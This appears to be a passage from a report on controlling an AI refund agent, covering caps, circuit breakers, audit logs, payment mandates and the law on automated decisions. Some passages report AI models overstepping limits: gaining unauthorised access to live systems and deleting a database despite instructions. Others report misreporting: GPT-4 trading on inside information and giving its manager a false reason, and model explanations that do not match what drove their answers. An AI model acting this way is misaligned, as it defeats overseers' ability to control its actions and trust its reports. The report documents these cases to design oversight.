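### Which decisions to sample

A purely random sample contains few of the cases most likely to cause serious losses. If 200 of the 9,200 decisions are high-value or unusual, a random 300 will include only six or seven of them. The retailer could instead review 100 of these and 200 of the rest:

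| Group | Decisions | Reviewed | Found wrong | Estimated total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-value or unusual | 200 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| All others | 9,000 | 200 | 1 | 45 |

The estimate for the whole day is 65 errors, or 0.7%. Dividing the 11 errors by the 300 reviews would give 3.7%, which is too high because unusual cases make up a much larger share of the sample than of the day. The estimate of 45 is very uncertain because it is based on a single error, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to about 250.

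The retailer can also define the groups by the agent's stated confidence, even if it is inaccurate. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that reviewing mostly low-confidence answers leaves too few confident errors in the sample. They tested ways to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on exam questions from 200 checked answers. The estimate was typically off by 2.5 percentage points when they sampled each confidence group in proportion to its size, and by 4.6 when they took equal numbers from every group. A simple random sample would have been off by about 2.8, so adding extra unusual cases can make the overall estimate worse. Adding them is still worthwhile for finding expensive mistakes, but the retailer should keep a large part of the sample random. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes an algorithm that automatically chooses some records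 at random and others from the groups that add most to the uncertainty.

A second language model could audit all 9,200 decisions, but people would have to check a sample of its verdicts to find out how often it is wrong. Choi and colleagues calculated whether using a second model in this way reduces the human work needed to estimate accuracy. It did for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on text questions and for none on questions with images, even under favourable assumptions. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, yet using it would have taken four times as many human checks as reviewing the answers directly. High accuracy can also be misleading because, if 99% of refund decisions are right, a judge that approves everything is 99% accurate but finds no errors. A model can still be useful for picking out suspicious cases for people to review.

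### Why a limit on each refund doesn't limit the total

Suppose the retailer lowers its limit for automatic refunds to $200. At 920 decisions an hour, the agent could still pay 5,000 refunds of $199, a total of $995,000, in less than six hours. This could happen if the software had a fault or if fraudsters shared a story that gets refunds approved.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026) uses a simulated refund desk to compare a fixed cap with a budget for the agent's total exposure to risk. The average loss was $302 with no limits and $287 with the cap. A budget that left the agent about as much freedom as the cap reduced the loss to $147, and a somewhat tighter one reduced it to $52. The size of these reductions depends on the loss the simulation assigns to each mistake. The cap's weakness doesn't depend on those values, because the cap stays the same however many refunds the agent has already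 paid.

The retailer therefore needs caps on totals. If it normally refunds $30,000 an hour and $300,000 a day, it could set the caps at $45,000 and $350,000. On top of normal refunds, the caps would allow only 75 of the $199 payments in an hour and about 250 in a day. The loss from the fault would be about $50,000 instead of $995,000. Separate caps for each customer, card and product would catch smaller problems. But no cap will reveal a fraudster who takes $1,000 a day, because refunds vary by more than that. The retailer has to find such losses by sampling.

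The software has to count each payment before making it. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending, mostly on calls to language models, from public reports. He found that the usual tools detect an overrun only after the agent has committed to the call. Agents working in parallel can also exceed a cap together. If the hourly total is $44,950, two agents can both read that figure and each issue a $40 refund, which brings the total to $45,030 and puts it over the cap. With hundreds of agents, the excess could be large. In one of Khan's tests, agents that shared an unprotected counter went over the cap in all 30 runs, but they never did when only one agent could update the counter at a time.

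The total should also include payments whose outcome is unknown, or a series of lost replies could hide a large overspend. *Agent libOS* counts the full reserved amount for these payments.

### Circuit breakers and kill switches

A cap holds any payment that would exceed it. A circuit breaker automatically stops the whole system when a total or an error rate passes a limit, and a kill switch lets a person stop it manually. The refund desk's breaker might trip if payments in ten minutes reach $10,000, double the normal amount, or if the payment system suddenly rejects a large share of refunds.

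Automatic stops matter because people may not notice a fault in time. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes three incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, one of which nobody detected for months. In the same article, engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make a mistake worse by acting further on it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends budgets for tool calls, time and risk, partly because they set a point at which the agent must stop, escalate or roll back.

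The stop has to act on the payment software, for example by cancelling the credential that allows refunds, because telling the agent to stop isn't enough. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes an agent that deleted a live database during a freeze on changes in July 2025, after acknowledging an instruction not to touch live systems. The paper also reports that its own software had a limit that looked correct to an operator but wasn't enforced. It suggests asking which test would fail if somebody deleted the enforcement code. The retailer can run such a test on a copy of its system by submitting refunds until they pass the cap and checking that the next one is blocked.

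Stopping the refund agent for an hour leaves about 920 extra cases, more than nine hours' work for the retailer's eight reviewers. Most of these cases should therefore wait for the agent to restart. For less serious alarms, the breaker could lower the automatic limit to $20 instead of stopping every refund.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Securities trading has the longest record of both automatic limits and failures without them. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

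The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces Knight's erroneous trades to a technician who missed one of eight servers when installing new software. That server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once activated it. The old code relied on a counter to stop buying or selling once a customer's order was complete. Knight had moved that counter in 2005 and never retested the code. When 212 customer orders reached the server, it kept sending orders for them and made over 4 million trades.

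Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million cap, but Knight hadn't connected the cap to the software that sent orders. Instead, staff had to watch a screen that didn't show the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

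Staff first tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, but this made things worse by activating the old code there too. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

The order also mentions that Knight lacked a simple check comparing the orders leaving its system with those that had entered it. The retailer can likewise count approved refunds and completed payments, and stop if payments exceed approvals. This would catch repeated payments early, whatever caused them.

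### Citigroup's mistaken basket

Ten years later, on 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of shares but created orders to sell $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, explains that the trader typed 58 million into the units field instead of the dollar field. The trader then checked the total in another field, but a price feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale.

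Several controls then took effect. The trader could dismiss soft warnings with a click but couldn't override hard limits.

| Control | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion or 200 million shares in one stock | Hard | Stopped $248 billion |
| $50 million in one stock | Soft | Trader overrode it |
| $100 million for the whole basket | Soft | Couldn't show the total; trader overrode it |
| Final confirmation showing $196 billion | Soft | Trader clicked "OK" |
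| $4 billion for the whole basket | Hard | Existed only in New York |

The pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only 18 at a time, and the trader could dismiss the soft ones without scrolling. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* says 65 of them were hard blocks. After the trader confirmed the rest, the trading system rejected another $7 billion and later suspended $163 billion of orders that had begun to execute. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, about 14 minutes after placing it, and lost $48 million. Markets Media's *Citi Fined £61.6m for ‘Fat Finger’ Trade* (2024) reports that the two regulators fined it a combined £61.6 million.

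In this case the hard limits stopped more than half of the mistaken sale before it left the trader's system, and the soft warnings stopped none of it. Soft warnings may still prevent other mistakes, but regulators don't investigate the ones that traders correct after seeing a warning. The hard limit for a single stock was $2 billion, which was too loose to stop 291 orders averaging about $670 million each. A hard limit on the sale's total value would have cancelled them all, and Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013.

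A refund desk needs both hard limits and soft warnings. Refunds on an order should never total more than the price paid, so that limit should be hard. A soft warning suits a refund that is unusual but often legitimate, such as a third refund to one customer in a month. The warning should show the employee the total in one line and require a reason before the payment goes through. When the total is missing, as Citigroup's was, the software should hold the payment.

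### What the SEC's market access rule requires

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and Knight was the first firm charged under it. The rule covers brokers with direct access to American securities markets, but most of its requirements (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) have an obvious equivalent at a refund desk.

| Requirement for brokers | Equivalent at the refund desk |
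|---|---|
| Reject orders that would exceed a preset total for a customer or the firm | Caps for each customer and for all refunds |
| Reject orders of unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates | Limits on single refunds and a check for earlier ones |
| Keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits | Neither the agent nor its supplier can change the caps |
| Give surveillance staff immediate reports of trades | A live list of completed refunds |
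| Review the controls at least once a year and have the chief executive certify them | A yearly review that the decision owner signs |

The rule doesn't set dollar amounts. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that a broker must be able to show why it chose a threshold and how it checks that the threshold is still suitable. It also says that purely manual trades can have manual checks, but if any electronic system helps carry out a trade, the pre-trade checks must be automated.

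FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), from the body that supervises American brokers, lists mistakes that firms still make: unreasonable limits, separate control systems that nobody considers together, and temporary increases in limits with no process for reversing them. Its recommended practices include testing that hard limits trigger. For soft limits, it suggests that staff record why they released an order and that a supervisor review those reasons separately.

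Reviewing a list of controls doesn't show whether they are sufficient. Knight's own review before the rule took effect mostly confirmed that its existing controls worked. It didn't consider what would happen if the system that sent orders malfunctioned.

### Releasing changes and restarting

A staged release first gives a new version of the agent a small share of the work. If the new version received a random 5% of requests, it would settle about 460 cases a day. If 5% of its decisions were wrong, the retailer would lose $1,150 a day, instead of $23,000 under a full release. Employees could review 300 of the 460 decisions and, if they found no errors, raise the share to 25%, then to 100%.

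The stages of a rollout have to include real work. Knight installed its software over several days, but the orders that needed it didn't arrive until 1 August, so the earlier stages were unlikely to reveal that Knight had missed a server.

Restarting after a stop needs its own rules. If the payment system was down and has recovered, the software can resume by itself. If a cap on totals or an error rate triggered the stop, a named person should first find the cause and confirm the repair on a test copy. The agent should then restart with a small share of cases, and the held refunds should go through all the checks again. The retailer should also test in advance that it can return to the previous version, because Knight made its problem worse when it removed its new code.

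Somebody with the authority to act must also be on duty. On the day of Citigroup's mistake, the team that normally monitored such trades was on leave. The desk covering for it didn't escalate 284 alerts about large orders. Another team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and its warning email came 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

### Prior approval or action within limits?

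Some security guidance calls for a person to approve every financial transaction, on the grounds that software can lose a great deal before anybody reacts and the firm may never get the money back. Others favour bounded autonomy, in which the agent acts alone within fixed limits and the firm reverses mistakes quickly. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) raises the problem of scale, since companies will soon run thousands of agents. At the refund desk, having people approve everything would cost $50,000 a day, and approval fatigue would make their reviews less reliable.

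Human approval is only one kind of check before an action. Trading firms rely on automated checks for electronic orders because no person could keep up. Fast reversal, however, is a poor safeguard for payments that the retailer often can't reclaim, so the retailer has to rely mainly on its caps.

Prior approval is right when one mistake could do serious, irreversible harm and such cases are rare enough for people to review carefully. Examples are deleting customer records, paying $900 to a new account, and raising the agent's own limits. Bounded autonomy is right for frequent, similar decisions where the retailer can afford the largest loss its caps allow, such as $40 refunds to the original card. It is also right when waiting would do more harm than a mistake, for example when the agent halts shipments of an overheating blender.

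Decisions that are both frequent and irreversible don't fit either approach well. If the agent sends thousands of messages a day that could reveal personal data, people can't review them all or take them back. The retailer should change the task so that the agent has no access to that data, or so that few messages need it.

### Widening and narrowing the limits

The retailer can widen the agent's limits as evidence accumulates. Suppose it wants to raise the automatic refund limit from $500 to $700. A wrong refund in that range costs about $600 and a review costs $5, so automation is cheaper if the error rate is below 5 ÷ 600, or 0.83%. By the rule of three, the retailer needs about 360 decisions without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below that level. With one error, it would need about 570 decisions in total.

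The retailer can collect this evidence without risking money, because reviewers already decide these refunds. The agent records the decision it would have made, the reviewers decide without seeing it, and software compares the two. If 20 such refunds arrive each day, collecting 360 takes 18 days. Raising the limit would then save a modest amount, up to $100 a day in review costs. Fraudsters may start to claim $690 once they learn that nobody reviews those claims, so the retailer should keep sampling the new range heavily.

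If the retailer checks the results every day and widens the limit as soon as they look good enough, it is more likely to be misled by a lucky run. It should fix the number of cases in advance or use a method that allows for repeated checks, such as the running confidence limits in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*.

The retailer should require less evidence to lower the limit than to raise it, because a delay in lowering it does more harm. Suppose the usual error rate is 1% and employees review 300 random decisions a day, so they normally find about three errors. The retailer could lower the limit whenever they find eight or more. This would cause a false alarm about once in 85 days. If the error rate tripled, the retailer would detect the increase on the first day about two times in three. A lower limit sends more cases to reviewers who have little spare time, so where possible the retailer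 should lower it only for the product or type of claim that caused the errors.

Any temporary change needs an end date. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock after its price moved by 5%. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, the bank raised the threshold to 15%, and it didn't review it again until after the mistaken sale in May 2022. According to the FCA, the 5% threshold would have suspended more of the orders.

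## Records and named responsibility inside the firm

When a customer disputes a decision weeks later, the retailer needs to know whether it can reconstruct the decision, whether a particular person is accountable for it, and whether that person could have changed it. A firm can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. Each of Cigna's denials had a doctor's name on it, but a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim has almost no chance to change the outcome.

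Reconstruction has to work before the other two can. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that an agent system can be accountable only if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for somebody to check what it did and trace who was responsible.

### A record of one disputed refund

On 12 May, a customer writes that a $640 coffee machine never arrived. The agent proposes to refuse a refund because the courier's data shows a signed delivery. The claim is above $500, so it goes to a reviewer, who agrees and refuses. Two weeks later, the customer complains again and encloses a letter in which the courier admits that it never delivered the machine. A shortened decision record looks like this:

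| Field | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 12 May, 10:04, order 2071: "never arrived" | What the customer asked for |
| Inputs as seen | Paid $640, refunded $0, courier status "delivered, signed" dated 9 May | What the agent and the reviewer could know |
| Versions | Model and settings, prompt 31, rules 12, courier feed 8 | Whether a recent change caused the error |
| Checks | Own order: pass. Within price paid: pass. At most $500: fail, sent to a person | Whether the guardrails worked |
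| Proposal | Refuse: "courier confirms signed delivery" | What reason the agent gave |
| Authority | Refund agent 2 may only propose above $500; reviewer 14 may decide up to $1,000 | Whether each had permission |
| Review | Reviewer 14 opened the case at 10:31 and refused at 10:35; her screen showed the status without its date | What she could have noticed |
| Action | Refusal sent at 10:35, no payment | What actually took effect |

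An investigator compares the record with the courier's own log, which shows that the status changed to "returned to depot" on 10 May. The retailer's courier feed had stopped updating on 9 May, so the agent and the reviewer both relied on a status that was three days old, and her screen did not show how old it was. The retailer should pay the refund, repair the feed and show the date of each status on the reviewer's screen. It can also search for every other refusal since 9 May that relied on the feed.

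The record has to contain the status the reviewer saw. If it contained only a link to the courier's page, the investigator would open the link, read a later status, "returned to depot", and wrongly conclude that the reviewer had ignored it.

A single missing field in the log can make it impossible to tell whether a rule was followed. Nian and colleagues classify each check of a rule as complied, violated or undecidable. If the retailer requires approval before a large refusal and the record omits the time of approval, nobody can tell whether the reviewer agreed before or after the message went out. The record should also include blocked attempts. Otherwise, an approved refund may look routine even though the rules blocked the agent's first two versions of the call.

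Few systems in the research literature record this much. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, checked studies of trading agents for five elements: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link from each order to its purpose or authorisation, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. No study recorded more than three. *Brain API* (2026) compares its own decision records with an ordinary log of allowed and rejected requests. Its records were enough to answer all six of the paper's audit questions, while the log was enough for only two. However, two of the six questions concern rejected alternatives, which an ordinary checker never receives.

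It is hard to know in advance which details will matter. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) points out that the person giving an account and the person demanding it may disagree about what is relevant, and that relevance can change over time. For example, the date of a courier status seems unimportant but matters when the feed breaks. The retailer should therefore store each tool's full response instead of a few chosen fields.

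### Why the agent's explanation isn't enough

The agent's stated reason matches the stored courier status, so it accurately describes something the agent read. That match doesn't prove that the status caused the refusal. The agent might have refused because the customer had complained before, and then given the courier status as the reason.

In a survey, Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 played a trader under pressure and received inside information. In most runs the model traded on the information, and it usually gave its manager a false reason for doing so. In another study they cite, models explained which inputs had mattered to their answers on financial tasks, but the explanations didn't match the inputs that had driven those answers. GPT-4 is an old model, but the survey, published in November 2026, still ranks an agent's own account as the weakest type of evidence.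 Internal logs and reruns rank higher, and records held by outsiders, such as a broker's statement, rank highest.

The retailer can test the explanation by changing the input. It could run the coffee machine case 20 times with the status "delivered, signed" and 20 times with "returned to depot". If the agent refuses 19 times with the first status and once with the second, the status very probably affects its decision. This test shows how the agent tends to behave, which isn't quite the same as why it refused on 12 May.

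### Why a rerun may give a different answer

A single rerun would show much less. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed repeated runs of agents on invented financial cases. Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, all three runs quarantined a faulty trade record, but only the first also called the tool for escalating to a person. If the retailer compared only final decisions, it would miss that difference.

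Some of this variation comes from settings that make a model choose its words partly at random, but removing the randomness doesn't eliminate the variation. With its randomness setting at zero, GPT-OSS 20B gave the same answer in all eight runs on only 86% of compliance cases.

The remaining variation comes largely from rounding. Computers round sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes several users' requests together and that the size of the group can change how it does the arithmetic. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how a tiny difference can change which word the model picks next when two are almost equally likely. The rest of the answer may then differ too. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) finds that reusing stored calculations from earlier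 text can also change an answer, even when the server handles one request at a time.

A retailer that rents its model can't control any of this, and the supplier may have replaced the model before the dispute begins. So the record has to show what the agent did, because the retailer can't count on reproducing the result from the same inputs.

### Records that show tampering

Software can corrupt a record by accident, and an employee who wanted to hide a mistake could do more damage. In Khatchadourian's experiments, the program that ran the tests rewrote the logs of cases where decisions had changed, replacing the tool results with empty lists. It also logged a randomness setting of zero for the Claude models, though it had never sent them that setting.

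A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. Software computes a hash of each record, which is a short code that changes if anything in the record changes. Each new hash also covers the one before it:

$$h_t = H(\text{record}_t,\ h_{t-1})$$

If somebody edits the courier status in the record of 12 May, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. However, a person who controls the whole log could hide the edit by recalculating every later hash. Nian and colleagues therefore rank chained hashes above a log that merely forbids deletion, but below digitally signed records, which outsiders can verify without trusting the firm's system. The retailer could also send its latest hash to its accountants every evening, so that a rewritten log would no longer match the hash they hold.

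Records can be protected against tampering with little delay. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checks each tool call and writes a signed, chained record of it. He and Yu built a system for cloud computing in which each record includes the agent's proposal, its justification, the result of the check, the action and a hash of the facts used. The firm still has to keep a copy of those facts, because the hash can only show whether the copy has changed.

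A tamper-evident log can also preserve a false entry. The courier status was already out of date when the software recorded it, and this was visible only in the courier's own log. The retailer should regularly compare its records with those of its courier and card processor.

### An identity for each agent

The retailer can identify refund agent 2 in the record only if that agent has its own login. If five agents and the night staff share one account, the retailer can't tell who issued a refund, and it can't cancel one agent's access without locking out everybody else.

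Agents that pass work to each other need a record of the whole chain of requests, as well as a name. Tallam explains that existing permission software typically identifies only the most recent caller. If the refund agent asks a shipping agent to issue a voucher, the log records the shipping agent but not the connection to the refund. Tallam's design keeps the whole chain and allows an action only if every caller in it has permission. If the refund agent may pay up to $500 and the shipping agent up to $5,000, the shipping agent can pay at most $500 while working for the refund agent. This prevents the refund agent from getting around its own limit by asking an agent with a higher one.

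Working out afterwards which agent and which step caused a failure is unreliable. On a benchmark of failed tasks that Ren and colleagues cite, the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step 14.2% of the time.

### Signed mandates for purchases

Customers have started to use agents too, which creates a new kind of dispute. A customer may ask for a refund on a $40 blender because her shopping agent bought it and, she says, she never wanted one. A signed mandate is a digital statement of what she authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates to tie a purchase to the customer's instruction. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase made while the customer is away works as follows:

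1. The customer approves limits, such as one blender for at most $50, on a screen that no language model controls. The signed limits form an "open" mandate, which names her agent's digital key and should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. The retailer sends the agent a signed basket with the blender and its price.
3. The agent signs two "closed" mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment, and a hash ties both to that exact basket.
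4. The retailer and the payment companies use ordinary software to check the signatures and the limits, then return signed receipts.

In a dispute, the retailer can recompute the hashes and show that the purchase fell within limits the customer had signed. If the agent had chosen a $60 blender, the check in step 4 should have rejected it.

The mandate can't show whether the blender arrived cracked. It also doesn't prove that the customer got what she meant, because the shopping agent drafts the mandate and AP2 doesn't govern how the agent interprets her request. If she asks for a hand blender and the agent writes "blender", she approves the mistake by signing unless she notices it on the screen. AP2 doesn't specify how long firms must keep mandates or how they should use them to settle disputes.

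AP2 is not yet a finished industry standard. In April 2026 Google released version 0.2, which added support for purchases made without the customer present, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards (Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). A FIDO group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is using AP2 as a starting point for specifications. Mastercard contributed a related system, Verifiable Intent. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, describes it as the evidence layer that lets banks and shops check what a user approved.

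In September, FIDO's chief executive said the main tasks were still ahead, in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). Shops can already support mandates through UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, an optional extension to a shopping protocol, but only if the customer's platform also uses the extension. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents. It would let the companies involved in a payment see what the customer had authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). For now, the retailer should accept mandates as useful evidence but expect many agent purchases to arrive without one.

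### Dividing the duties

A record can list everyone involved in an error without making clear who should have prevented it. The retailer can settle this in advance by giving each role a duty and enough authority to carry it out.

| Role | Answers for | Must be able to |
|---|---|---|
| Decision owner | The overall results, the limits and the number of reviewers | Change all three, or stop using the agent |
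| Rule writer | Whether the rules match the written policy | Delay a rule that nobody has tested |
| Reviewer | Her own decision, given what she could see | Refuse, ask for evidence or pass the case on |
| Operator | Stopping the system when something goes wrong | Cancel the agent's access without asking first |
| Supplier | Whether the model and software work as described | Announce changes in advance and provide logs |

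In the coffee machine case, the company that supplied the courier feed has to fix it. The decision owner has to find the other affected customers and explain the error to them, and blaming the supplier doesn't fulfill that duty. The owner also chose a screen that left out the date.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides responsibility for record-keeping in a similar way. Developers build logging into the agent, the firm that uses it configures and protects the logs, and whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents keeps the agents' records consistent. The retailer should write the supplier's part into the contract, since suppliers sometimes update hosted models without notice.

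These duties are fair only if the decision owner actually has the power to carry them out. If the finance director decides how many reviewers to hire, the finance director should answer for rushed reviews, not the decision owner.

### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The person protects the system by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In an example from *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a medical chatbot recommends a harmful combination of drugs, and the hospital blames the nurse whose job was to check the chatbot.

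It is harder to assign responsibility for the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), the software predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact but didn't warn the safety driver until 0.2 seconds before, too late for anyone to react. The driver had also been inattentive, and someone watching the road might have seen the pedestrian without a warning, so the driver was partly to blame. But blaming the driver didn't explain why Uber's system warned so late or relied on a person to stay alert with little to do.

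People seem inclined to blame the human. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), participants shifted responsibility towards the human member of a team and away from the AI. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone while an AI limited them to six, four, two or one of the possible responses. How responsible they considered the AI and its developer didn't change with the number of options, even though an overseer with one option has no choice.

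Named reviewers at the refund desk could easily become a crumple zone. The agent sends them about 240 wrong proposals a day. If they caught 75%, far more than Anthropic's testers did, 60 would still get through. That is seven or eight a day for each reviewer, or almost 1,900 each in a working year. When a customer disputes one of these decisions, the record will show a reviewer's name. Disciplining that reviewer would punish her mainly because the customer happened to complain, and it wouldn't change the agent's accuracy or the five-minute reviews.

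If the record left out names, the retailer couldn't identify a reviewer who approves everything unread, and a careful reviewer couldn't prove what she had seen. In the coffee machine case, the stored screen shows that reviewer 14 wasn't at fault. When the record is less clear, the retailer can give the same case, with the same screen and time limit, to the other seven reviewers. If most of them make the same mistake, the cause is probably the screen, the workload or the agent's proposal. If none do, the first reviewer may need training.

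People can also put all the blame on the machine. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) calls this the mirror image of Elish's idea, since it protects the people and institutions behind the model. "The AI made a mistake" explains the coffee machine case no better than "the reviewer should have noticed", because neither mentions the broken feed.

### What logging costs

Storage is cheap. If each request produces 200 kilobytes of text and a 3-megabyte photograph, the retailer adds about 32 gigabytes a day, or nearly 12,000 a year. At an assumed $0.02 per gigabyte a month, storing a full year's records costs about $235 a month, which is less than the cost of four hours of a reviewer's time.

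Privacy is a bigger problem. The records contain addresses, complaints, photographs of people's homes and sometimes descriptions of injuries, so a thief would learn far more from them than from a list of payments. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests removing sensitive details, limiting how long firms keep records, or storing summaries. Summaries are the least useful of these in a dispute. In the coffee machine case, a summary such as "courier evidence supports delivery" would have omitted the date that resolved it. It would be better to keep full records for a limited period, within the legal minimum and maximum, and let only a few named people open them.

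Deleting a customer's details can break a chain of hashes. The retailer can avoid this by storing the details separately and putting only their hash in the chain. It computes the hash from the details and a random secret, so that nobody can guess the details from the hash. When the retention period ends, the retailer deletes the details and the secret, and the hashes in the chain still match.

Records are also useless if nobody acts on them, as happened with Knight Capital's 97 emails. Ren and colleagues propose that ordinary software should keep the records, rerun decisions and compare them with outside sources. A language model would then draft findings, citing specific records, for a person to approve.

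The retailer can start more simply by having software apply the fixed rules to all 10,000 records every night and count how many complied, broke a rule or were undecidable. A jump in undecidable results means a field has gone missing. Once a month, an employee who had no part in the cases can also try to reconstruct ten decisions from the records alone. At one hour per decision and $60 an hour, this costs $600 a month and reveals gaps while the retailer can still ask the people involved what happened.

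## What the law requires of automated decisions

A retailer can mostly choose how carefully to review and record a $40 refund. If it refuses to refund a cracked blender, the legal question is whether it owed the customer the money. A lender has less freedom. Few people have a right to a loan, so the law regulates how the lender decides: what part a human plays in the decision, what reasons the applicant gets and how they can object. These duties vary widely from place to place, and some important ones don't apply until 2027.

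### When a person has to take part

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person request human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

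In 2023, courts made it harder for firms to avoid Article 22's rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who signs everything. On 4 April, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber argued that a specialist team in Kraków had checked the cases, but the company didn't show that the team had the knowledge to do more than follow the software, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before their accounts were closed. The court considered the human involvement little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. In a parallel case against the ride-hailing company Ola, the court also treated drivers' fraud scores and earnings profiles as automated decisions.

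The SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of 7 December 2023 deals with decisions split between firms. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had scored an applicant whom a lender then refused. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender decided. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. Without this ruling, the bureau, which knew how the score worked, would have owed the applicant no explanation, and the lender could have said that it didn't know.

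The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed Britain's restriction on solely automated decisions, replacing Article 22 in UK law with provisions that took effect in February 2026. The test is still whether a decision is solely automated, which now means that it has no "meaningful human involvement". Firms no longer need a contract, a law or consent to justify most such decisions, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Firms must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, get a person to intervene and contest the result.

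California and Colorado each list the areas their rules cover, including lending, housing, jobs and health care. They differ on whether human review exempts a decision from those rules.

| Law | Automated decisions covered | Effect of a reviewer who really decides |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | The article no longer applies |
| UK law since 2026 | The same | The special safeguards no longer apply |
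| California's rules | Those in listed areas where software replaces human judgement | The rules no longer apply |
| Colorado's law | Those in listed areas that software materially influences | The law still applies |

California's rules do not apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers any output that is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A lender whose employees review every file this way would therefore be exempt from California's rules but not Colorado's.

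### Contesting a decision

In the retailer's system described earlier, rules and models picked out the exceptions. A right to contest lets the person affected by a decision create an exception by asking the firm to reopen a case it considers closed. They can do this only if they know that software helped make the decision and what the software relied on.

A phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible account of how the system had actually used her data. The court said that a copy of the algorithm wouldn't be enough, but that showing how different data would have changed the result might help.

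California's rules require a firm to notify people before it uses the software and to give them an explanation afterwards if they ask. People can also opt out of the automated decision, though in many cases the firm can instead offer an appeal to someone with authority to overturn it. These duties and Colorado's law take effect on the same day, 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). California's rules are narrower than they first appear because the state's privacy law exempts smaller businesses and data that federal financial-privacy law already covers, including much of what a bank knows about a loan applicant.

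Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. The governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave the start date as 1 January 2027. Under the new law, a lender must tell applicants that it uses automated decision-making software. If it rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role in plain language. The applicant can then correct wrong data and request "meaningful human review", which the lender must provide as far as is commercially reasonable.

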